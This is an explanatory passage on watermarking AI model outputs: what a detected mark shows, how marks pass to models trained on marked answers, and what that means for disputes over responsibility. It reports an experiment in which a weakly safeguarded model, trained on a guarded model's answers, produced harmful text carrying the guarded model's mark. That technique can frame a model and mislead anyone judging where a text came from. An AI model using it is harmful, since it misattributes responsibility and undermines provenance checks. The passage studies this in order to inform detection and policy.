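A company can run the same test on a rival's model, but a positive result doesn't prove that the rival broke any terms, since it could have collected marked answers from the web. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the test through chat access found nothing when marked text made up 10 per cent or less of the training data. Scraped pages would seldom exceed that share, so a positive result through chat access would suggest that the rival had trained on the company's answers in bulk. If the rival then trained its model further on other text, the test would probably miss the watermark, unless the rival also published the weights.

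### A mark from the wrong model

Anthropic writes that a detected mark can show only that Claude "was likely involved with the content at some point". If another model is trained on Claude's answers, any mark it inherits also matches Claude's key, even though Claude was involved only through that model's training data.

Gu and colleagues showed how someone could use an inherited watermark to make harmful text look like another model's. They trained Alpaca, a model with few safeguards, on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which had refused every question in a harmful set. Alpaca then answered 71 per cent of those questions. Its typical harmful answer carried Llama's mark so strongly that only about one in 500 unmarked texts would match it. They conclude that a mark should be used to show that some model wrote a text, but not to blame a particular one. Their experiment used a green list with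 a one-token window, which passes to a newly trained model far more easily than the marks companies use now.

An inherited watermark matters less for copyright, because a machine still chose the words. It matters more in a dispute over who is responsible for the text. The company whose key matches the watermark would have no record of the conversation, and its terms would not cover the person who published the text. An inherited watermark helps a training-data filter, which can then remove some machine-written text that nobody deliberately watermarked.
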